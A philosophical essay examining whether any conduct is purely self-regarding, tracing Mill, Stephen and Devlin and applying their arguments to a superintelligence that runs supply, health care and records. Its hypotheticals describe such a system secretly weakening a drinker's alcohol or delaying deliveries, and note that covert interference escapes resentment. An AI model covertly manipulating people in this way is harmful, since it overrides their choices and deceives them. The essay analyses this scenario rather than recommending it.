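# Is any conduct purely self-regarding? Mill, Stephen, Devlin and a world shaped by superintelligence

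## Mill's principle, the objection to it, and the setting of a superintelligence

The harm principle holds that a society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), and people still invoke it when they argue about drugs, gambling or dangerous sports. It protects very little unless some conduct concerns the agent alone, and critics have long doubted that any does. The judge James Fitzjames Stephen argued in 1873 that every act affects others. Patrick Devlin, also a judge, argued around 1960 that nobody can mark off a private area in advance, appealing to the numbers of people involved and to shared morality.

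Mill anticipated the objection and gave three replies to it. They suited a world in which a person's private habits had mostly faint effects on strangers, and hardly anyone could trace those effects. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, might tie each person's choices to everyone else's. Few writers have asked which of Mill's replies would still hold then, so much of the answer has to come from applying his text to cases he could not have foreseen.

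### What the principle rules out

Under Mill's rule, preventing harm to others can justify using force against someone, but making him happier, wiser or more virtuous cannot: "His own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Other people may still reason and plead with him. In chapter IV Mill also allows them to press unwanted advice on him, avoid his company, warn their friends about him and think him a fool. They may not set out to punish him, whether through the courts or through organized opinion, which Mill thought could be harder to escape than many laws.

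Cutting off the supply of something can also be a form of compulsion. Nearly half of the American states had banned the sale of alcohol by the time Mill wrote, and he treated these laws as an attack on the drinker, since a state "might just as well forbid him to drink wine" as deliberately make wine impossible to get. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that a tax meant only to make drink harder to obtain differs from a ban only in degree. On this reasoning, an AI that controlled production and delivery would be coercing people if it stopped a habit by letting the supply run out, even if no law had changed and nobody had reproached them.

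Mill's principle covers adults "in the maturity of their faculties". He excludes children and, in a passage that has aged badly, whole societies he called backward. His test for those societies is whether their people have become able to improve through conviction or persuasion. This test sets a threshold and does not compare the governed with whoever governs them. An adult who can follow reasons is therefore still covered by the principle, even if a superintelligence is so much cleverer that the adult might seem like a child next to it.

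Mill does not think that harm to others always justifies coercion. Someone who wins a place in a competitive examination disappoints the losers, and Mill thinks society should allow this. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets him as holding that harm is always a reason to interfere, but one that other reasons can outweigh. The entry also distinguishes two readings of his principle. On the narrower reading, society may restrict a person only to stop that person from harming others. On the wider reading, it may restrict a person to prevent harm to others, whatever the source of the harm. Mill's examples favour the wider reading, since he would compel people to testify in court and to save a stranger's life. The choice of reading makes a large difference once an AI can see many ways to prevent harm, because on the wider reading people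 could be required to help prevent harm they did not cause.

### "Directly, and in the first instance"

Mill uses "self-regarding" for conduct that his principle leaves free from interference. Such conduct affects only the person himself, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent and participation". It includes thought and feeling, tastes and plans of life, and whatever consenting adults do together without harming anyone else. On this basis, Mill wants to establish a protected sphere of choices in which a person's own decision stands, whatever others think best.

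He then explains that conduct affecting "only" the agent means conduct that does so "directly, and in the first instance", and he grants that "whatever affects himself, may affect others through himself". A critic therefore has to show that the indirect effects of private acts are of a kind that should cancel the protection, not merely that such effects exist. But Mill needs to give a reason for treating indirect harm differently from direct harm, since a child whose father spent his wages on drink is just as hungry as one whose dinner was stolen.

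### The objection as Mill states it

In Chapter IV of *On Liberty*, Mill has an imagined opponent state the objection at full strength. "No person is an entirely isolated being", the opponent says, and serious damage to oneself always affects at least the people closest to one. Mill groups these effects in a single paragraph, but they reach other people in different ways.

Some of the loss falls on dependants. A man who wastes his property harms the people it supported, and if he ruins his health or his mind, he harms everyone who relied on him for part of their happiness. These victims can be identified, and some of them could say what they have lost.

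The community loses as well. Wasted property usually reduces the general stock of resources. A man who has wrecked himself cannot perform the services he owes to his fellow creatures, and may end up living on their charity. It is much harder to say who is worse off in these cases, or by how much. The opponent therefore adds that if such conduct were very common, hardly any crime would subtract more from the general sum of good.

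A person's vices can corrupt others by example even if they cause no loss of money or labour. People who see or hear of the vices may imitate them, so the opponent would compel the person to control himself. Unlike the other two channels, this one depends on people finding out.

Mill's opponent also asks whether society should protect foolish adults from themselves. We can set aside this separate question because it would arise even if their conduct affected nobody else.

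Mill does not dispute that self-inflicted damage can spread to family and, in a smaller degree, to society at large. His replies are about which of these effects give society authority:

- Society may step in where conduct causes definite damage, or a definite risk of it, to an individual or to the public, but it should put up with injury that is "merely contingent" or "constructive".
- When a habit leads someone to break a specific obligation, such as a debt or a policeman's duty to be sober on his shift, society may punish the breach and must leave the habit alone.
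- The example of a person who harms only himself does more good than harm on the whole, since whoever sees the misconduct usually sees its painful results too.

### A person who drinks alone

One case is enough to set out the whole argument. In 1859, a man who lives alone drinks at home every night. He is a competent adult who pays for his drink, owes nothing to anyone, and has no family to support. He has never been violent when drunk, arrives at work sober, and keeps his curtains closed.

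These details rule out the exceptions Mill allowed. He would put a special restriction on anyone already convicted of violence while drunk. He would force a father who neglected his children to support them, by compulsory labour if necessary. He would punish a soldier drunk on duty, and he accepted laws against public indecency. Without these exceptions, the case is one of ordinary drunkenness, which he says "is not a fit subject for legislative interference".

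The man's drinking still affects others. He may have a sister who worries, he probably gets less done than he could, he may one day need poor relief, and the neighbours may know about the bottles. The temperance campaigners of the 1850s thought such effects were enough to justify interference. Mill quotes the secretary of their Alliance, who claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights" by stirring up disorder, by creating misery that he paid taxes to support, and by surrounding his path with moral dangers. The second complaint is about the loss to the community, and the third comes close to corruption by example. Mill answered that this amounts to a right that everyone else behave exactly as they ought, and that "there is no violation of liberty which it would not justify".

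A textbook edition from Fountainhead Press uses nearly the same case. Its editor credits Mill with the view that a man may get drunk every evening in his own house, and objects that Mill does not discuss the social costs, such as those to the health care system. This is unfair to chapter IV, where Mill includes burdens on the community in the objection he sets out. But the example is useful because it shows how institutions have made the same drinking affect other people more directly than it did in 1859. When people pool the cost of medicine, strangers help pay for a drinker's illness through their taxes or premiums, and somebody can at least begin to estimate the amount.

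### Idealized values and the promise of a protected sphere

For an AI, the question arises from an attempt to make it helpful. People often ask for things they would not want if they understood the situation, so a very powerful system that simply did as they asked could do them great harm. One remedy is to aim it at people's idealized values, meaning what they would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

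The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would respect his decision but defeat what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, proposes CEV only for an advanced system whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it, and advises against it for a first AI.

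Fred would change his mind as soon as he looked in the boxes. The drinker is a harder case, because he may know what the drink is doing to him and want it anyway, while a better-informed and more self-controlled version of him would want to stop. Yudkowsky's advice for dealings between human beings is close to Mill's. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a superintelligence, for which he thinks different precautions apply.

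Before agreeing to live under such a system, people might well ask for a promise that their present preferences will decide some part of their lives, whatever their idealized selves would choose. Someone would then have to specify which choices the promise covers. The obvious candidates are choices that affect only the chooser, but this is Mill's category, and it faces the same objection, that no choice affects only the chooser.

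CEV includes no such guarantee at the outset. Yudkowsky hoped that the result would be a few background rules and would "not optimize every detail of individual lives", but he did not build this hope into the initial design. A correspondent pressed him to guarantee a dissenting minority power over only themselves. He declined to write in a Bill of Rights, arguing that "Either humanity has the power of determination, or the programmers do", though he guessed that whatever replaced the first system would contain one. He also refused to start from each individual's separate volition, mainly because humanity could move from a collective arrangement to an individual one but not back. He also thought that people sometimes affect each other without consent, and that a world without such effects would lose much of human nature.

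Arbital describes a looser safeguard. The AI should stop a rogue AI from destroying humanity, because nearly everyone would want that under extrapolation, but it should stay out of pizza toppings, because people's extrapolated wishes about them would differ. This protects a choice only while extrapolated wishes about it diverge. If most people, fully informed, would want nobody to drink alone every night, the solitary drinker would lose this protection unless the wishes on his side were strong enough to counter theirs, which CEV allows.

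Thomas Cederborg comes nearer to a protected sphere in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He criticises a version of CEV in which people's representatives bargain with one another, because it gives extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt others. He proposes giving each person meaningful influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that refer to that person. In later comments on the post, he calls this condition necessary but far from sufficient. It would give the drinker a say over his neighbours' wish that he stop, but not obviously over their wish for cheaper medicine, which does not refer to him, even though an AI might satisfy that wish by cutting off his supply of alcohol.

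A person's "present preferences" may also not be their own. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people form their wants through interaction, so a system that satisfies preferences it helped to produce may be shaping people instead of serving them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the whole framing of CEV as a search for a hidden goal that all humanity shares. Neither doubt removes the need for a boundary, because an AI that followed some other standard would still have to decide which choices, if any, to treat as the chooser's own business.

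Suppose the drinker lives in a world that a superintelligence largely runs. It manages the distillery and the delivery, the hospitals and the insurance, and most of the work. It acts on idealized values, with a promise of a protected sphere. The man himself is the same as in 1859. He is competent and solvent, has no dependants, has hurt nobody, and drinks in private. But the system has a record of every bottle, and it may be able to estimate, as no official could in 1859, who else will be worse off if he drinks the next one. It also serves the wishes of his sister and of strangers who use the same hospitals. He has heard its advice and places his order anyway. The system must now treat the evening as his own affair or as something on which others have a claim. An effect on others cannot settle the question, because anything else he did with the evening would also affect them.

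## Stephen's argument that every act affects others

Stephen at first sided with Mill. *Mr. Mill on Political Liberty*, a February 1859 review of *On Liberty* that he probably wrote, approvingly describes Mill's view that people may deserve punishment for failing in their duties to others but never merely for failing in their duties to themselves. The reviewer wrote that "No man can cut himself off from his fellows", but saw no conflict between this fact and Mill's distinction.

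Fourteen years later Stephen rejected the distinction in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, which appeared as newspaper articles from November 1872 and as a book in March 1873. Stuart Warner (1993), in *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, attributes Stephen's change of mind to the Reform Act of 1867, which roughly doubled the electorate, to his time as a legal official in India, to Mill's book on the subjection of women, and to further reflection. Stephen had probably changed his opinion about what society may do when people affect one another, since these events taught him nothing new about cause and effect.

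Stephen was still a utilitarian of a practical sort, who judged laws by their effects on people's well-being. Mill was a utilitarian too, so Stephen could attack him without first settling what makes anything good.

### Acts in time and acts in space

Stephen compares separating self-regarding acts from acts that regard others to separating acts that happen in time from acts that happen in space. Every act happens at some time and in some place, and in the same way, he argues, every act does or may affect both the agent and other people. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to sort acts into self-regarding ones and ones that regard others.

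Stephen's comparison claims too much, because acts differ greatly in how much they affect other people, while no act is more "in time" than another. A man who drinks alone at home affects his neighbours far less than the man who owns the distillery. The law can draw a line based on a difference of degree, as it does when it sets an age of majority even though people mature gradually. Stephen also relies heavily on the words "or may". If he had to show that every quiet evening at home had actually affected somebody, he would often fail. Counting possible effects makes his claim almost impossible to deny, but the mere possibility that an act will affect someone is a weak reason to interfere with it.

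We can set the argument out in three steps:

1. Every act affects people other than the agent, or may do so.
2. Whatever affects others, or may do so, is open to society's judgment.
3. Therefore, no class of acts is exempt from society's judgment.

"Open to society's judgment" means that society may consider whether to compel the person, and may do so only if the case is good enough. Stephen concludes only that nobody can rule out compulsion for a whole class of acts before looking at the particulars.

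The first premise is causal, and in principle we could check it by following what happens after people act. The second, about what an effect entitles society to do, is normative, so tracing effects could not establish it. The conclusion needs both premises. Every breath a person takes warms the room very slightly for the next person, but nobody infers that society may ration breaths. That inference would also need a rule that makes such effects society's business. The second premise alone doesn't threaten Mill's position either, because if some acts affected nobody, they would remain exempt.

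Mill had already granted the causal premise, or something close to it, when he admitted that what affects a person may affect others through him. He disputes the second premise. A superintelligence could make the causal premise far more vivid by replacing Stephen's "may affect" with a list of the people affected and an estimate for each. But that list would still not establish which of those effects give anyone a right to interfere.

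### Morley's attempt to shorten the list of effects

John Morley, a writer and disciple of Mill, attacked the premise that every act affects others by limiting what counts as an effect. He wanted to exclude remote effects and what he called "indirect and negative consequences", meaning the useful things a person neglects while doing something that otherwise affects only himself. If a drinker could have spent his evening teaching a neighbour's son to read, the boy's missed lesson would not count as an effect of the drinking.

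Leaving out negative consequences, meaning missed opportunities, makes sense because any way of spending an evening rules out all the others. If these counted, even going to bed early would be a public matter. Leaving out remote effects is harder to defend, because remoteness comes in degrees and someone has to decide which effects are too remote to count. Stephen answered Morley and another critic in a long preface to his second edition in 1874, and The Spectator was inclined to think that he had the best of the argument. His comparison with time and space is hard for Morley to answer, since a distant effect is still an effect, just as a distant place is still a place.

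The philosopher C. L. Ten makes a more damaging criticism of Morley in *The Traditional Interpretation*, on the Victorian Web. He argues that some of the effects Mill plainly meant to disregard, such as the loathing people feel at what someone does, are neither remote nor negative. Ten borrows Robert Paul Wolff's example of a devout Calvinist, who may suffer as much from having a Catholic in the community as from a blow to the face. Mill discussed a mostly Muslim country that bans pork because the majority finds eating it revolting. He accepted that the revulsion was real but denied that it justified the ban.

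The drinker's sister is in a similar position. She loses no money or help when he opens a bottle, but she is miserable tonight because she knows about it. Morley's filter doesn't exclude her misery, so some private acts still affect other people. Ten concludes that Mill must have been distinguishing between kinds of effect, and that for Mill disgust or disapproval is never by itself a good reason to interfere. This leaves open whether the idea of a person's interests can draw that distinction. Either way, Ten's point is about which effects count as reasons, so it bears on Stephen's normative premise, which is the one Morley should have challenged in defending Mill.

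### Why Stephen thought that any effect could count

Stephen's support for the normative premise comes from his view of liberty. *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* argues that if we use the word "liberty" in a definite sense, it is "quite impossible to regard it either as a good thing or a bad one". For Stephen, liberty is the absence of restraint, and its value depends on what the restraint was doing. He compared it to a hole in a water pipe. To decide where the hole should go and how big it should be, we have to study water and pipes and ask what we want the water for, rather than study holes in general. He therefore thought we should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion "in particular cases", and he saw no reason to exclude any effect.

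Stephen also thought that society already judged nearly everything. He writes that for every act the criminal law prevents, fear of the neighbours' disapproval, of punishment after death or of one's own conscience prevents innumerable others. Mill's objection to punishment by organized opinion looked to him like an attempt to take away most of what makes people behave decently.

Even if every effect matters, a utilitarian need not conclude that society should weigh the effects of each act afresh. A hospital may forbid its doctors to take presents from patients, although most presents are harmless, because doctors who judged each one for themselves would too often judge badly. The hospital considers the effects of presents when it chooses the rule, and afterwards the staff follow it. Mill could defend his protected sphere in the same way, agreeing with Stephen about how far effects spread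 and how much they matter, but denying that each effect is a reason to reconsider the protection.

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian of the next generation, thought that Stephen had found the right arguments against *On Liberty*, although his 1873 *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* is mostly unflattering. Sidgwick found a good deal of wilful paradox in Stephen's book. He also found some inconsistency, because Stephen attacks Mill and the followers of the French philosopher Auguste Comte in turn without noticing that they disagree about how far society should influence the individual. But he agreed with Stephen that in *On Liberty* Mill seemed to forget the limits of utilitarian method and tried to lay down absolute practical maxims. This criticism weakens a strong presumption much less than it weakens a rule with no exceptions, and Morley defended only a strong presumption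 when he put the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict liberty.

### Stephen's test for compulsion

Stephen replaces Mill's distinction with three tests. He holds that compulsion is justified only if its object is good, it will achieve that object, and its drawbacks are not too great.

Suppose a magistrate in Stephen's day wants to stop the solitary drinker. Stephen could easily have accepted that the man would be better off sober. But the magistrate cannot learn what happens behind closed curtains without informers or searches, which would disturb many sober households. If he fines the man, the man can buy his next bottle more discreetly. Stephen's test would therefore probably leave the drinker alone, as Mill's principle does, though Mill could have reached that answer without knowing how the law would be enforced.

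Much depends on what Stephen means by compulsion. The Spectator reported that he held people to be acting freely when moved by hope and under compulsion when moved by fear. The magazine objected that hope and fear are often the same motive described in two ways. A woman who marries in the hope of comfort may equally be marrying for fear of poverty, and it is hard to see why only the second description should make her unfree.

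The objection would be more serious if one system controlled most of what people hope for. A superintelligence could offer the drinker a bigger house if he stopped, or threaten him with a smaller one if he carried on. Both could give him the same choice between houses. Whether we call it an offer or a threat depends on which house we think he would otherwise have had, and the system would also control that.

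### The tongs and the eyelash

Although Stephen refused to exempt any class of acts, he was firm about privacy, which he said law and public opinion "ought in all cases whatever scrupulously to respect". Using either to regulate family life, love or friendship, he said, was like trying to get an eyelash out of someone's eye with tongs, which may put out the eye but will never get hold of the eyelash.

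"In all cases whatever" sounds like the sort of guarantee Stephen would not let Mill have. We can reconcile the two by treating privacy as a result of Stephen's own test. An eyelash in the eye hurts, so removing it is a good object. But the tongs cannot grip it, and they may blind the man, which would be far too great a harm. Nothing in the comparison implies that the eyelash is nobody else's business, and a doctor with better tools would be right to take it out. Devlin later set somewhat similar practical limits on the law.

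*Mr. Mill on Political Liberty* shows how much privacy people had in 1859 simply because society could not reach them. The reviewer says that each person in a great city is as isolated in his own house "as if he lived in the Great Desert". Society could make a man wear the right hat, shave and avoid shocking stupid people in conversation. In practice, he could choose what to read, how to educate his children and whether to have any religion. The reviewer offers this as a cheerful correction to Mill, who thought that individuality was dying out. But it describes conditions in 1859, and new means of watching people could make it false.

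### A finer instrument

In a world largely run by a superintelligence, the system would already have a record of every bottle, so it would need no informers to watch the drinker. It could make his drinks slightly weaker each month, or delay a delivery on the nights when he is most likely to go to bed without one. Sober households would notice nothing. If his sobriety was a good object in 1873, it still is, and compulsion could now achieve it with very little harm, so Stephen's test would no longer protect the drinker's evenings. Stephen never considered an instrument like this and might have hated it, but he wanted to keep the law out of private life because its tools were too coarse, and that reason gives no grounds for objecting to precise ones.

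Stephen's definition of compulsion makes matters worse. If the system weakens the man's drink without telling him, he acts from neither hope nor fear, so by that definition nobody has compelled him and the test does not apply. Even under a wider definition, secret interference may pass the test more easily than open interference, because resentment is one of the main harms of interfering with people and they cannot resent what they never discover.

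The test also gives a ground for restraint in the cases that Stephen himself chose, love and friendship. A superintelligence could arrange for two people to meet every week, but if they came only because they feared the consequences of staying away, it would not have made them friends. Compulsion fails to attain its object here, however delicately it is applied. But this ground is narrow. It does not rule out breaking up a bad friendship, since a friendship that ends under pressure has still ended. Nor does it protect the drinker from compulsion, since he would be just as sober if he were forced to be.

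Another possible ground is that compulsion harms society in the long run. Morley argued that nobody can know for certain which new ways of living will prove valuable, and that even if we did, stamping out the worthless ones could stunt society's growth elsewhere. Both objections count by Stephen's standard, but a superintelligence might weaken them. Better forecasts would weaken the first, and more precise tools would do less damage to the rest of society. Stephen also admired prudent, steady and hardy people, and someone whose temptations quietly disappear gets little practice at resisting them. But he thought restraint formed such characters, so he might have asked the system for firmer discipline rather than more freedom.

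A superintelligence would have more trouble with the question of whether the object of compulsion is good. Stephen distrusted people who love humanity in the abstract, because they tend to sacrifice "that which living people do actually regard as constituting their happiness" to their own notions of what would make later generations happy. An AI that acted on idealized values could face a similar charge if it overrode what the drinker wants now. Its defenders could reply that it is consulting the man's own extrapolated wishes, not a reformer's theory. But Stephen also believed that good people have different ideas of goodness and always will. If he was right, more intelligence will not by itself settle whether the object is good. He still thought that people who disagree about the good would sometimes have to treat each other as enemies rather than leave one another alone.

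Even with precise tools, reviewing every choice on its merits would do harm, because people could not rely on any choice remaining theirs, even if the system never overruled them. Stephen had reason to care about this, since Warner describes how highly he valued property and the rule of law, whose procedures help to specify what people are free to do. He did not raise this objection to his own case-by-case method, but we can do so by applying his test to the practice of reviewing everything instead of to one man's drinking. That practice might well do too much harm to be justified. A fixed protected sphere would then be justified by the security it gives people, even though the acts inside it affect others. But this justification would still depend on a calculation. If a superintelligence could show that people would feel just as secure with a smaller sphere, or that they would never notice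 a few secret exceptions, Stephen's test would give it no reason to hold back.

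## Devlin's argument from numbers and shared morality

Stephen argued that every act affects other people, or may do so. Patrick Devlin was willing to suppose that one man's drinking hurt nobody but himself, and asked what would happen if enough people drank the same way. He also argued that private vice damages a society by weakening its shared morality. Devlin moved between these two arguments within a single paragraph, but they rest on different facts, so someone could accept one and reject the other.

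### The Wolfenden Report and the lecture of 1959

In September 1957 a British government committee under John Wolfenden recommended, by twelve votes to one, that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime. It also advised against making prostitution itself illegal, although it wanted prostitutes off the streets. It argued, much as Mill had, that the criminal law should keep public order and decency and protect people from injury and exploitation, and that beyond this there was a realm of private morality that was "not the law's business".

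Devlin (1959), in *The Enforcement of Morals*, a lecture he read to the British Academy that March, attacked this reasoning but took no position on the recommendations. According to The New York Review of Books, the committee had asked him for evidence as a judge who favoured reform, though many later writers assumed that he wanted homosexuality to remain a crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* adds that in 1965 he joined other law lords in publicly urging Parliament to change the law, which it did for England and Wales in 1967. Devlin could want the law to leave some conduct alone while still holding that lawmakers were entitled to regulate it. His position therefore gives no guarantee that such conduct will stay legal, because a later lawmaker could reverse the decision.

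### A quarter or a half of the population

Devlin's example was a man who gets drunk every night in his own home and perhaps hurts only himself. Devlin asked what society would be like if "a quarter or a half of the population" did the same. He concluded that nobody can set in theory how many people must get drunk before society may pass laws against drunkenness. He thought the same about gambling.

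The philosopher Joel Feinberg later used the term "accumulative harm" for harm that many people cause together but that no one person's action would be enough to cause. Kernohan, in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the fumes of many cars can make the air unhealthy. Devlin's drunkards are like the cars. He shows that a legislator who finds no victim of one man's drinking still has to check whether many drinkers together cause harm, but he does not show that the one man's drinking harms anyone by itself.

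Devlin was right that theory alone cannot tell us how many people can get drunk before society may intervene, because the number depends on how much sober labour the society needs. But there may still be a limit. An engineer must study a bridge to say how many lorries it will hold, but the bridge has a limit all the same, and the first lorry does not endanger it. Devlin may have meant only that the number depends on circumstances, and Mill could have agreed with that. But if he meant that society may therefore act at any number, his conclusion does not follow.

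The argument also needs some reason to expect the numbers to rise. Ten points out, in The Victorian Web's *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, that birth control and very large families would also cause serious problems if practised widely and indiscriminately, and that Devlin admitted this about celibacy. A society in which everyone was celibate would die out, but nobody proposes to ban monasteries, because few people want to be monks. A legislator who worries about drink should likewise have grounds for expecting a quarter of the population to take it up. With advanced AI, one such ground might be that many people take advice from the same system, so their habits change together.

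### Private vice and treason

Devlin's second argument starts from the claim that a group of people must share ideas about politics and about good and evil to be a society. He thought "the invisible bonds of common thought" held them together. His main example was marriage. England adopted monogamy because it was Christian, but in Devlin's view monogamy has since become part of the house in which everybody lives, and a non-Christian who wants to live there must accept it. He thought the institution of marriage would be in grave danger if people could each decide for themselves whether adultery was wrong.

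He then compared vice with treason. He argued that a society may defend its government against subversion, and that it needs an established morality as much as a government. He concluded that it is no more possible to define a sphere of private immorality than one of private subversive activity.

This argument could count against even the first offender, just as a single traitor may be too many. But it applies only to conduct that breaches the shared morality. In a country where people saw nothing wrong with getting drunk every night, it would give no reason to interfere with the solitary drinker, however many others drank as he did.

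Feinberg argues in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* that the comparison with treason is flawed. Subversion means changing a government by forbidden means, such as violence or bribery, when the constitution provides permitted ones, but morality has no constitution or legislature. The nearest thing to a legitimate way of changing it is to argue openly and live by one's own convictions without harming others. Feinberg thinks a state that uses force to shape moral beliefs when nobody is being harmed is plainly using illegitimate means. The comparison fits the drinker even less well, because he is not trying to change anybody's mind.

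### Sharing a highway

Devlin did not want the law to suppress every vice. He thought that individuals had a claim to be left alone and that society had a claim to protect its morals, and he compared these claims to rights over a road. A householder needs vehicles to stop outside his door, sometimes for a long time to unload, and the public needs to get past. Courts recognise that both have rights over the whole road and restrict both so that each keeps what is essential, rather than dividing the road into public and private areas.

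Real roads have loading bays, however. When a council paints one, it weighs the householder's deliveries against the public's need to get past. The council may later move the bay, but until then drivers don't have to justify each delivery. A protected sphere of conduct could work the same way. People would set its boundary because their conduct affects others, and they could protect what falls inside it without pretending that it affects nobody else.

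Devlin offered lawmakers "elastic" principles instead of a boundary. Lawmakers should tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, and punish only what lies beyond the limits of tolerance. Punishment requires a real feeling of reprobation and a deliberate judgment that the practice injures society, not just a majority's dislike. Devlin counted a moral judgment as society's if any twelve people picked at random for a jury could be expected to agree on it after discussion. Because the limits of tolerance shift from one generation to the next, the law should be slow to act on anything new. It should also respect privacy as far as possible and enforce only a minimum standard of conduct.

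These principles would probably spare the solitary drinker, as Stephen's practical limits would. But they make his freedom depend on what other people feel. Devlin treated disgust as a good sign that a society was reaching the limits of its tolerance, provided the disgust was "deeply felt and not manufactured". That condition would be hard to check if a superintelligence supplied most of what people read and heard about their neighbours.

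### Hart's demand for evidence

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered Devlin in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), which Burra (2018) excerpts in *HUL 360*, a packet of course readings. Hart distinguished a moderate claim from an extreme one. The moderate claim is that a society may enforce its morality because it would fall apart without it. The extreme claim is that enforcing morality is valuable in itself, even if the society would hold together without it. He thought Stephen held the extreme claim and Devlin, for most of his lecture, held the moderate one.

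The moderate claim is about cause and effect, so it needs evidence. Hart found no evidence in the lecture except a vague remark that in history the loosening of moral bonds is often the first stage of disintegration. He gave this no more credit than the Emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes.

Hart suspected that Devlin instead relied on two assumptions. The first was that morality is a seamless web, so that people who break the accepted rules about sex are likely to break the rules about stealing and killing too. Hart thought there was much evidence against this. The second was that a society is identical with the morality it has at a given moment. On that view, a society that came to tolerate what it used to condemn would have been replaced by a different society. Hart thought this absurd, and compared a change in morals to a peaceful change in a country's constitution.

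Devlin replied that he feared the interval between an old morality and a new one, not change itself, because a society cannot move straight from one to the other. Ten answers that people challenge only parts of their morality at a time, and that the parts they still accept can hold them together. Ten also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to coerce. If a sincere belief in coming collapse were enough to justify coercion, it would justify religious persecution wherever people feared dissenters.

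The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1983 only 17 per cent of the British population thought homosexuality not wrong at all, and that by 2019 about two thirds did. British society has given up much of the sexual morality that Devlin described, and it has not disintegrated. This is strong evidence against the idea that a breach in one part of a shared morality endangers the whole. It doesn't show that a society could give up any part, and Hart himself thought that no society could survive without rules against killing, stealing and dishonesty.

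The drinker's privacy is a further difficulty for Devlin. Leaving imitation aside, a breach of shared morality can hardly weaken other people's beliefs if they never learn of it. Devlin could say that the drinker's own beliefs count too, but one man's lapse does very little to weaken shared morality, and Devlin would have to fall back on numbers to show a large effect. If an AI had a record of every bottle and wanted to protect shared morality, it could start by not disclosing the record.

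Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expected most readers to conclude that there was "no salvaging" the disintegration thesis or the analogy with treason. Devlin's reputation has nevertheless recovered. According to *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue marking fifty years of Hart's book thought Devlin had the better of the argument. Readers can admire Devlin without accepting the disintegration thesis. Feinberg was impressed by his point that judges punish a wicked offender more severely than a less blameworthy one who did the same harm, which is hard to explain if harm is all that matters in law. Feinberg thought a liberal could answer that the law exists to prevent harm but must punish fairly. Either way, the point concerns people who have already harmed somebody, so it does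 not apply to the solitary drinker, who has harmed nobody else.

### When the harm is to the public

Ten separates Devlin's two arguments more sharply than Devlin did. If heavy drinking weakens people, it weakens them whether or not their neighbours disapprove. What one society considers debauchery might be part of another's cherished morality, and it would do just as much physical damage there. A temperate country and a hard-drinking one would therefore have the same reason to worry about mass drunkenness, but neither could use it to justify enforcing its morality.

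Feinberg thought that even the argument from shared morality was "really an application of the public harm principle". By public harm he meant damage to practices and institutions that serve the public interest, rather than injury to particular people. Ten agrees, and argues that Mill's idea of harm covers both kinds. If private vice did destroy societies, Mill's own principle would allow the law to suppress it. The majority's disgust would then be a warning of harm, not the harm itself. Mill saw the danger too, and wrote in his essay on Coleridge that every lasting society had had some fixed point which its members agreed in holding sacred.

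This reading leaves Mill and Devlin disagreeing about facts, but it makes Mill's principle easier to satisfy. In *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, Harcourt (1999) describes how fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their liquor stores and bars. The mayor defended the votes by citing home values, children and the quality of life, and denied that he was trying to impose prohibition. Residents could still drink at home. Harcourt argues that people now make plausible claims of harm about practically every vice, so asking whether conduct does any harm rules almost nothing out. The harm principle also gives no guidance on how to weigh one harm against another. A superintelligence would make this harder, since it could truthfully estimate some harm from nearly anything.

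### A threshold of 250,000 drinkers

It therefore matters where public harm begins and what a law would do about it. Suppose a population of one million can staff its hospitals and fire brigades as long as no more than 250,000 people are drunk on the same night. If more people are drunk than that, services start to fail and other people get hurt.

The first person to get drunk does no public harm. Another 249,999 people can join him without causing any, so stopping him at that point would still protect nobody. The 250,001st drinker takes the population over the threshold, but he is no more to blame than the others, because he did only what they did. Any one of the 250,001, including the first, could have prevented the harm by staying sober. The first man's drinking at home has become dangerous because of what strangers did.

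Now suppose that 300,000 people want to drink every night, and that 50,000 of them would have to stay sober to avoid the harm. If services collapse all at once when the number of drinkers passes the threshold, 50,000 people have to stop together to do any good, and each drinker can truthfully say that his own sobriety would leave 299,999 others drunk and change nothing. If services get worse gradually, so that one more patient goes untreated for every hundred drinkers over the threshold, 500 patients will go untreated, and each person who stays sober reduces that number by a hundredth of a patient on average.

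The harm would end once 50,000 of the 300,000 drinkers stopped, so a ban would coerce the other 250,000 for no gain in safety. A cap would avoid this, but someone would have to choose between people with equally good claims to a drink. A rota could share the burden by asking each of them to stay sober for five nights in every thirty. A tax would leave the choice to the drinkers. If every extra pound on the price of a night's drinking led 10,000 people to give it up, a five-pound tax would be enough, though it would burden the poor most. Mill objected to taxes meant only to make drink harder to obtain, but this one would be meant to keep the hospitals running. His principle could therefore allow a cap or a tax if there were 300,000 drinkers, but would give no reason for either if there were 100,000.

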